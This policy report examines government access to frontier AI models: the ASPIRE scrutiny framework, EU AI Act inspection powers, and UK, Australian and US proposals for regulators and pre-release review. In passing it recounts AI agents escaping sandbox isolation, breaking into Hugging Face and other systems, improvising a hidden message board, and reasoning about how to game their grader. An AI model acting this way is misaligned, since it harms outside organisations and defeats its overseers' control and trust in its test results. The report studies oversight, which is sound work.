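# Government access to frontier AI systems, and the independence and expertise of those who regulate them

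## What government access to frontier AI means

Government access to frontier AI is the ability of a public body to test an advanced AI model, examine its internal workings, read the developer's records or question its staff. The developer may agree to this access, or a law may require it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best. Access can range from sending a model questions and reading its answers to examining its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

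### The information problem

Governments seek access because a developer knows more about its model than the outsiders who have to decide whether it is safe. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as partly an information problem. Outsiders need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend, and how it affects the world once people use it, and the developer holds most of the evidence on all three.

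Developers have some good reasons to keep part of that evidence private. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But Anderljung and colleagues also expect developers to face incentives similar to those of the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data on the harm their products did. A developer may also avoid looking hard for flaws, or may look in good faith and miss some, because a model can behave in so many ways that no single company is likely to find every serious one. Publishing more would help only up to a point, since much of the important evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outsiders to examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

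Information can also fail to spread within a company, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

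In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. Yet the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that agents had improvised a message board to share what they found. An official who questioned those leaders that week would probably have received an honest but wrong answer. This is a reason to let inspectors see records and talk to staff instead of relying on what management reports. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that covered only testing before release would not have applied to it.

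Anderljung and colleagues propose external scrutiny as the remedy, meaning evaluation, auditing or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by people the developer does not employ. Government access is one way to provide it. Officials can do the work themselves or require a developer to give access to academics, non-profits or private firms.

### Institutes, regulators and auditors

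Discussions of who should inspect AI companies often don't distinguish between testing a model, compelling its developer to do something, and certifying that the developer has met a standard.

Governments test frontier models through AI security institutes, public bodies that also do research but cannot compel or punish anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding document, gives two reasons for the state to do this work itself: developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and only governments can test for some dangers to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers,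 but it cannot delay the launch. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the company and the public body disagree about a model's safety.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or action and impose penalties. The European Commission has such powers over the most capable models on the EU market, including the power to inspect them. Britain has regulators for data protection, competition and online safety, but none with equivalent powers over AI models. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British regulators can neither test an AI system before its release nor block a release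 that poses an unacceptable risk.

An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and reports the results. Brundage and colleagues have in mind private firms and non-profits with deep access to confidential material, including staff interviews and governance records. Such an auditor has no right of entry of its own, so either the company must hire it or a law must make the audit compulsory. How much its findings matter depends on who acts on them, whether that is an insurer, a government buyer, the company's board or a regulator.

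When a company announces that a government institute tested its new model, readers may take this for approval, although the institute approved nothing and could not have stopped the release. A regulator with no testers of its own has legal authority but little idea of where to use it. The plans that appeared in Britain and Australia in November 2026 keep these roles apart, though one body could in principle hold several of them. Under the British plan, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, a separate regulator would enforce the limits, and independent evaluators would verify what developers claim. Under the Australian plan, described in the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections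 For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the rules and the existing AI Safety Institute would give it technical advice.

### What effective scrutiny requires

Scrutiny can fail even when everyone agrees to it, and failed scrutiny may be worse than none because it falsely reassures people. Anderljung and colleagues drew on failures in other industries to compile six requirements, which they call the ASPIRE framework: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

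Access means that the people scrutinising a model can get what they need to answer their question. Developers train public chatbots to refuse many dangerous requests, so someone who tests only the public version learns little about what the model could do if a user got past the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have the version without safety training, the ability to train the model further, earlier models in the same family, and information about the training data. Wider access also increases the risk that the model will leak, which can't be undone. As a partial solution, they propose "structured access", in which evaluators work through a controlled cloud interface and never hold a copy of the model.

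A searching attitude means being willing to look for problems that no checklist mentions. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and AI developers could game a fixed set of tests in a similar way. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to try to "break" a model by provoking bad behaviour, and to "stretch" it by finding the upper limit of its abilities. They suggest having several teams compete and paying those that expose flaws. They also want legal protection for good-faith research, because evaluators who fear a lawsuit will test only what the checklist covers. In 2023 the worry was that developers would game the tests. Models can do so too, according to OpenAI's account of the July incident, in which some agents found the published paper and code for their test online and reasoned at length about how the grader would mark them.

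Proportionality means that scrutiny should grow with the risk a model poses. Aviation authorities, for example, examine a new aircraft design more closely than a change to an old one. Examining every AI model equally closely would occupy scarce evaluators with minor updates and leave them too little time for new kinds of model. But nobody knows how capable a model is before testing it. Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators predict a model's capabilities from those of its predecessors, then tighten or relax scrutiny as results come in.

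Resources are time, money and computing power. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process rushed by the company's delivery schedule. They recommended at least six months of evaluation for models of GPT-4's generation, which is what OpenAI's GPT-4 received before its release in 2023, and more as risks grew. Practice has not moved in that direction. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, a draft US executive order that leaked in May 2026 would have given the government new models 90 days before launch, but some of the companies involved wanted 14 days.

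Assessing frontier AI takes both broad and deep expertise, which is hard for any single organisation to have. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, takes knowledge of pathogens and of countering weapons proliferation, and perhaps only a few people in government have it. The committee that oversaw the auditor of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, lacked expertise and resources, which was one reason nobody corrected the auditor's failure to report fraud there.

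Enron also shows why scrutiny must be independent. Its auditors were too close to the management whose accounts they checked and had incentives not to criticise. Anderljung and colleagues, building on AI audit research by Deborah Raji and others, argue that scrutiny is independent only when the developer gives up some control over four decisions.

1. Selection and pay. A developer that chooses its scrutinisers and sets their fees can put pressure on them, and they will know that a harsh report may cost them the next contract.
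2. Scope and methods. A developer that sets the questions can put the important ones off limits.
3. Access. Whoever decides what a scrutiniser may see has a veto over the whole exercise, since work that depends on access stops when access does.
4. What happens to the results. A finding is of little use if a confidentiality agreement keeps it from the people who could act on it.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how much the second decision matters. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events but not the early warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before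 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. For information about those warnings, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company is candid about a good deal but is still describing its own conduct.

The developer does not always make the third decision alone. In September 2026 AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The British government announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. A foreign government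 can evidently restrict an institute's access to a model, a possibility the 2023 list does not cover.

ASPIRE is based on lessons from accounting, cars and aircraft rather than on experience with AI oversight, of which there was very little in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues also concede that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more influence over developers for that to happen. Much of the history since 2023 concerns that influence.

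### From voluntary commitments to legislation

Government access to frontier AI began with promises from companies. In 2023, fifteen leading AI companies signed the White House Voluntary AI Commitments, which called for outside red-teaming of their models, and the UK put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give the UK access to their most advanced models before release, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* records. The UK's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own institute, in the Department of Commerce, in the same month as the summit, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

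Despite the promises, by May 2024 the British institute had still not gained access to some developers' models for the testing that was supposed to be its main work. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. Parliament had not given anyone the power to require it.

China and the European Union were the first to adopt binding rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In the United States, the states acted before Congress. California's statute, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI law. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent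 audits from 2028. The duty to disclose that Tam describes in California does not by itself give officials a right to test the model and check whether the disclosure is accurate.

The incidents of 2026 then brought the question before national legislatures. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. After learning that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare data portal, Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. Eight days later the British committee published its call for statutory powers, citing agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

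By early December 2026 none of these national plans had become law. Australia has published no draft bill, no thresholds and no starting date. In the US Congress, the Frontier Act would require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would make certain developers keep the ability to shut their systems down; Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, date both bills to July. Britain's AI minister said in August that legislation could follow if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for independent experts to be able to check developers' handling of risk. But in 

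*We need to draw a line in the sand*, an account of remarks published by 10 Downing Street, presents AISI's help with evaluation as optional for companies.

There are now four competing positions on government access. The British committee and the Australian government want a regulator that can require developers to open their models to independent evaluation and can penalise those that refuse. Supporters of review before release want the government to examine each frontier model before the public can use it, and some also want it to have the power to withhold approval. Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the inspection to private auditors and have a publicly backed body set standards for the auditors and discipline them. Defenders of voluntary testing, which the British and US national governments still use, argue that cooperation gives officials early access to models without harming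 innovation, as they expect compulsion would.

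## The case for a regulator with legal power to inspect models

Supporters of a regulator point out that companies can stop cooperating. For this reason, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access, disclosure of incidents or action on disagreements about safety. The committee credits companies' cooperation with making AISI's "invaluable" work possible, and does not claim that cooperation has failed. But it objects that companies decide how much the British state may learn about their models.

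### What voluntary cooperation leaves to the company

Most of the evidence concerns access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and with attracting skilled technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But they think this arrangement is under threat because AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

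That goodwill came under strain in 2026. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By October AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, but British law had given ministers no power to require these tests.

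These episodes show that access can disappear. They are weaker evidence that a statute would have preserved it, because the companies reportedly withheld it at the request of their own government.

The argument about incidents depends on what companies choose to report. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Business Committee's report partly answered her in November, listing the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in British safeguards.

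Governments could also learn about problems from companies' staff, but staff may have reasons to keep quiet. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees told the committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage people from raising concerns. These witnesses had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, so they are not a representative sample of staff. Even so, contracts that discourage complaints are a problem for any government that relies on staff to report what goes wrong.

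Disagreement between a company and a public body is the hardest of these problems to solve by cooperation. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Suppose AISI concluded that a model would help a criminal break into computer networks, and the developer replied that the model was below its own threshold for concern. Even if both were acting in good faith and AISI had all the access it wanted, nobody in Britain would have the authority to settle the disagreement.

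The committee therefore wants a regulator with powers beyond inspection. It could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants these measures included in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

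Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September by different reasoning. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it complains that the British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once somebody uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator to both set and enforce policy, whereas the Business Committee would leave ministers to decide which risks are acceptable. Sobel also said that no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. He presumably meant to include EU members, although a public body there already holds many of the powers that the two committees want.

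### The European procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that develop a model and put it on the market, which the Act calls providers. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through one of its departments, the AI Office. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce providers' duties.

The procedure normally begins with a request for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

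The AI Office can also invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, this dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other procedures for reducing them. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The AI Office decides whether to hold a dialogue, so a provider cannot demand one to delay an inspection.

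An evaluation is the stage at which officials test the model themselves. The AI Office can carry one out, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, on either of two grounds:

- It needs to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, and the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks from a systemic-risk model, meaning a general-purpose model subject to the Act's strictest duties. The Act has in mind especially cases where its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has issued a formal warning.

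Under the compliance ground, the Commission can test a model only when documents have not settled the question. The systemic-risk ground is much wider. It does not require officials to suspect a breach or to have requested documents first, and the panel's warning appears to be an example of a good reason to test rather than a condition. On that reading, the Commission could routinely test every systemic-risk model if it had enough staff.

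The Commission's request for access to the model must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Commission staff can test the model, or the Commission can appoint outside experts, whose ties to AI companies it must check.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

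A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by switching it off for everyone, but one that has published the weights can only stop offering them and can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. The Commons committee has this difficulty in mind when it lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a gap in British law.

Officials cannot switch off a company's model, so these measures depend on the provider carrying them out. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, fails to answer an information request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up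 to €600 million.

The fine is large, but it caps the cost of refusing an inspection. A company that expected to have to withdraw its most profitable model after an inspection might prefer to pay. The threat of a fine works best on companies that have little to hide or that value their reputation with European customers and officials.

### What officials may demand to see

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means". Under these terms, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for API access, the source code, the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it. They may demand every level of access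 that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation expressly allows them to ask for more.

Each request must suit the objectives of the evaluation, so officials cannot ask for the weights merely because the list includes them. After a proper request, the provider must remove any technical or other constraint that would materially impede the work. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity to prevent providers from offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The regulation does not specify whether a provider must supply a version of the model without safety training, which Anderljung and colleagues considered important. An evaluator could reasonably argue that trained refusals are among the constraints it forbids.

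The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of its officials' use of the model. A company that can read an evaluator's questions learns what the evaluator suspects. It could then prepare its answers, or adjust the model to do well on those tests without fixing the underlying problem. But logs also help a company notice when somebody is stealing its weights or misusing an account, so the regulation lets the Commission turn off only the logging of its own access, and only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Even this removes one of the ways a company could detect an intruder who had taken over an evaluator's account.

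Employee-level access means access to the company's systems, which is different from being able to interview its employees. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the Commission an express right to interview staff or enter a developer's offices. Officials can send the company written questions, but the answers come through its authorised representatives and probably its lawyers, who may know as little as OpenAI's leaders did in early July. The European powers would be more useful for finding out what a model can do than what people in the company know about it.

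A full investigation takes time, and a model can reach millions of people in the meantime. The regulation therefore allows interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market, before the Commission has opened formal proceedings. These measures require both urgency, due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

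Danger alone is therefore not enough, though in practice the two conditions may often be met together. The Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an urgent danger from a model is some evidence that its provider has not done so. A company facing such an order would probably also question its legal basis. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings, and a court might have to decide whether blocking a product counts as such an arrangement.

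Most of the provider's safeguards apply later, when the Commission is considering a fine. The provider receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they must not share it with the company. A provider can also ask for more time and object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent.

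Providers have weaker protections at the access stage. The Commission has to give its reasons, choose a form of access that suits its purpose and make sure any outside experts can keep what they see secure. But the regulation does not require it to hear the provider before ordering access, and the provider cannot see the file until the Commission issues its preliminary findings. Supporters of inspection would say it is right to favour the inspector here, because an inspection is meant to find out whether there is anything to accuse the company of. A provider that thinks an order is unlawful can still challenge it in the EU's courts.

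The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each formal step it takes, such as a request for documents or for access, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten. Time spent in court does not count. A company that hid a serious problem in August 2026 could face a fine in 2036. The prospect of a fine might deter concealment, but a fine in 2036 would come far too late to prevent any harm from the model.

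### Whether an unused power produces knowledge

The Commission has not had these powers for long. The implementing regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first requests for information in late August and more questions in November. So far, the Commission is known only to have requested documents and explanations, which do not in themselves give an inspector access to a model.

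Supporters of compulsion can reply that a power may work without anyone using it. A provider that knows the Commission can order access to its weights has a reason to answer written questions fully, in the hope of avoiding such an order. On this view, the August requests were more useful than the same questions from an institute would have been, because the Commission could go on to demand access. Outsiders cannot easily test this, since they would need to compare the answers the Commission receives with those companies give voluntarily. The November questions don't settle it either. Officials may have asked them because the first answers were incomplete, or only because they had learned enough to ask better questions.

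Even if the threat works, it mainly gets a company to disclose what it already knows. No penalty can make a company disclose a flaw it has not found, so somebody has to look for it. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models without the power to compel anyone, which complicates the case for a regulator. Its staff have also had three years of practice. A regulator that used its inspection power only in emergencies would not have had that practice when an emergency came.

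The power to inspect models is better seen as a backup for a testing programme than as a replacement for one. The Commons committee's plan, for example, would keep AISI as the source of technical evidence and add a regulator alongside it. The plan would also make scrutiny more regular by requiring a new assessment whenever a system changed materially. The EU could do something similar under the systemic-risk ground in Article 92 if the AI Office had enough staff.

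Combining testing and regulation could damage the cooperation that testing depends on. If AISI's findings can lead a regulator to delay a product, a developer's lawyers may advise its engineers to show AISI only what the law requires. The committee wants the regulator to be a separate body, which may reduce developers' reluctance to share but cannot remove it, because the plan relies on AISI's evidence reaching the people who set and enforce the limits.

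### The British bill and the Australian plan

British ministers have so far preferred smaller steps. Their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced to Parliament in November 2025, extends Britain's cyber security rules to more of the businesses that run its digital infrastructure, such as data centres. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised in its 14 October announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), to assess the Bill's new protections against the evidence it was hearing, including evidence on how companies test for safety and report incidents.

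Five weeks later the committee still listed model access and incident reporting among the gaps in British law, so it evidently did not think the Bill would close them. Cyber security law mainly protects networks from attack. A duty to secure a data centre, or to report a break-in, does not entitle an official to find out what the models running inside it can do.

At the end of November the Prime Minister created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street also announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards would give companies and inspectors a common measure of good practice and could later become the basis of a law, but until then companies would have no legal duty to follow them.

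Australia's proposals go further. Under the plan of 10 November, the new regulator would hold frontier AI companies operating in the country to "Australian AI Standards", which would require them to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A parliamentary committee has since worked out some of the detail in a final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee's 46 recommendations do not bind the government.

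The Australian committee envisages embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside a developer with continuing, "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. European officials can demand a similar level of access to a model, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose. An embedded evaluator wouldn't need to know in advance what to ask for. One at OpenAI might have heard the early warnings in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The benefit would depend on whether evaluators could attend the right meetings and had the standing to act on what they learned, and Australia has settled neither point.

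To address the fear that companies will hide problems from a body that can punish them, the committee also recommends extending "limited-use" protections. These would stop regulators from penalising companies based on information the companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. A developer that discovered a break-in could then report it quickly, knowing that regulators couldn't use the report to penalise it. A regulator could still investigate the same events independently and punish the company for what it found.

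This makes punishment harder in return for earlier warnings. That looks like a good exchange after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when other organisations need to know at once whether their systems are at risk. It is less attractive if a company can protect itself by reporting misconduct just before an investigator would have found it. Much would depend on how easily regulators could get the same evidence by other means.

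### Developers based abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. This is a serious problem for its proposal, though it affects some of the proposed powers much more than others.

A country can set conditions for selling a product to its residents wherever the maker is based. The AI Act does this for any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A provider from outside the Union must generally appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission can address its requests to somebody within its jurisdiction. The Commission calculates fines from worldwide turnover, so a company cannot reduce them by keeping its European subsidiary small. The Commission has leverage because companies want European customers, but companies can respond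 by releasing models late in Europe or not at all. A smaller market such as Britain or Australia would have less leverage.

The committee wants the regulator to have the power to suspend services and to pause training runs. Britain could enforce an order to suspend a service in the country, at least against a company with British customers and a British office, but it could not enforce an order to pause a training run in California. The power over training would therefore mostly matter for work done in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the power could apply to some of its work, but its American parent company could move that work elsewhere.

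Open-weight models are even harder for any one country to control. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and that they are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. A developer with no British office and no paying British customers, current or planned, would have little reason to open its records to a British inspector. The regulator could act against British businesses that used the model, but it would have to judge the model from the published weights. It could learn a good deal from them about what the model could do, but much less about how the developer had trained and tested it.

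The most difficult case would be a conflict with another government. If the White House asked an American company to keep a new model from foreign testers, and British law required the company to hand it over, the company would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. Most American companies would probably obey Washington. The EU could face the same conflict, because the European Commission's rules on access contain no exception for a provider whose own government has told it not to comply. A legal power would still give Britain some help. The company could not offer the model to British customers while withholding it from British inspectors, and ministers would at least find out that another government had intervened.

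Australia's parliamentary committee suggests a way to avoid some of these conflicts. According to Piper Alderman, developers that train their models offshore could meet the Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. One thorough evaluation by a trusted institute could then satisfy several governments, so a developer would not have to admit inspectors from each one. But if Australia relied on AISI's evaluation of an American model, its legal requirement would depend on whatever access the company voluntarily gives AISI.

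The Commons committee sees international agreement as the longer-term answer. It wants ministers to publish, within three months of its report, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access, and to assess the options for a treaty. It does not want domestic legislation to wait for the outcome.

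## The case for government review before release

Even when a regulator has the power to inspect a model, the developer can usually release it without waiting for the regulator. Officials who want to stop the model have to find a problem and act on it. If review is required before release, the developer has to wait until the government has examined the model. The difference matters most when officials are busy, short of staff or undecided, because the model then stays on the market under the EU's rules but stays off it under a strict system of review.

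Some forms of review are stricter than others. A government might only make developers wait for a fixed period, or it might require changes before release. The strictest form is a licence, which the government can refuse.

### Harms that a recall cannot undo

The best argument for making developers wait for review is that some harms are permanent. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly copies can spread. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

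A model that stays on its developer's servers can also do permanent damage. The developer can switch it off, but someone who has used it to design a pathogen keeps the design. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Such an order might prevent further harm from a hosted model, but it would come after the first harm.

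Supporters also argue, as the British government did when it set up AISI, that some tests need secret knowledge. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

This is a good reason for the state to do some of the testing, but a weaker reason to make the developer wait for it. AISI already tests models before release by agreement, and governments can give clearances to private experts, as they do to defence contractors. The case for a compulsory wait therefore depends mostly on irreversible harm and on companies that would not submit their models voluntarily. Rep. Josh Gottheimer raised the problem of unwilling companies in June 2026, after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews. His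 office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) grants that "good actors" work with the government, but warns against trusting that everybody will.

A review can also miss dangers that appear only later. Users found, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Developers and customers can also add tools to a model or train it further. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some abilities come to light only after a million people have used a model. This favours releasing a hosted model gradually and watching what happens, and taking more caution before releasing an open-weight model.

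### From licensing to the bills in Congress

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and shares its lead author with the paper that proposed ASPIRE. Its argument for licensing begins with the weakness of penalties, which a regulator imposes only after a developer has broken the rules. Under licensing, a developer would have to show beforehand that it met safety standards. If testers found no severe risks in a model, the developer could release it freely. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. It could not release a model whose severe risks nobody knew how to control.

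Anderljung and colleagues also considered licensing the development of models. A licence for release alone would miss unreleased models like the one behind most of OpenAI's July incident. Thieves can also steal a model before its release, and a company may use one internally for months or never release it. American law has similar controls in other fields. It requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registration and inspection for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

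The paper considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. It expresses concern that licensing would overburden developers of the models that existed in 2023. It also warns that premature rules could become rigid and hold back safety research, and that officials without enough expertise could fall under the industry's influence. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have been well placed to obtain licences, although the paper states that it does not speak for their employers.

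Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of the idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a December 2024 bill that lapsed, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had published no text, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

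### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered foundation models" together with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. The NSA is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. The bill targets the most powerful models, but press accounts give no compute threshold or other test for identifying them.

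Before releasing a covered model, its developer would have to do the following.

1. Give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* calls this "full access".
2. Wait up to 30 days while the NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA could extend the review once, by another 30 days.
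3. Carry out the NSA's recommendations, on which release would generally depend.

The developer would have to go through the process again before deploying a substantially modified version. If the government failed to finish its review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Under the bill, a company would have to follow the NSA's recommendations before it could sell its product. The NSA could therefore stop a release without an explicit veto, by recommending a safeguard that nobody knew how to build. But the bill covers only a few dangers. A model that deceived its users or escaped its developer's control would matter to the NSA's review mainly if that behaviour made a cyberattack or a weapon more likely.

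The right to release after a missed deadline protects developers from a slow agency and gives the NSA a reason to finish on time. However, reviews of the models that are hardest to assess are the most likely to run past the deadline. An understaffed NSA might clear familiar models on time but fail to finish testing an unfamiliar one before its developer could release it. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing a longer extension when testers had already found something serious, though developers would then be less certain about when they could launch.

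### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

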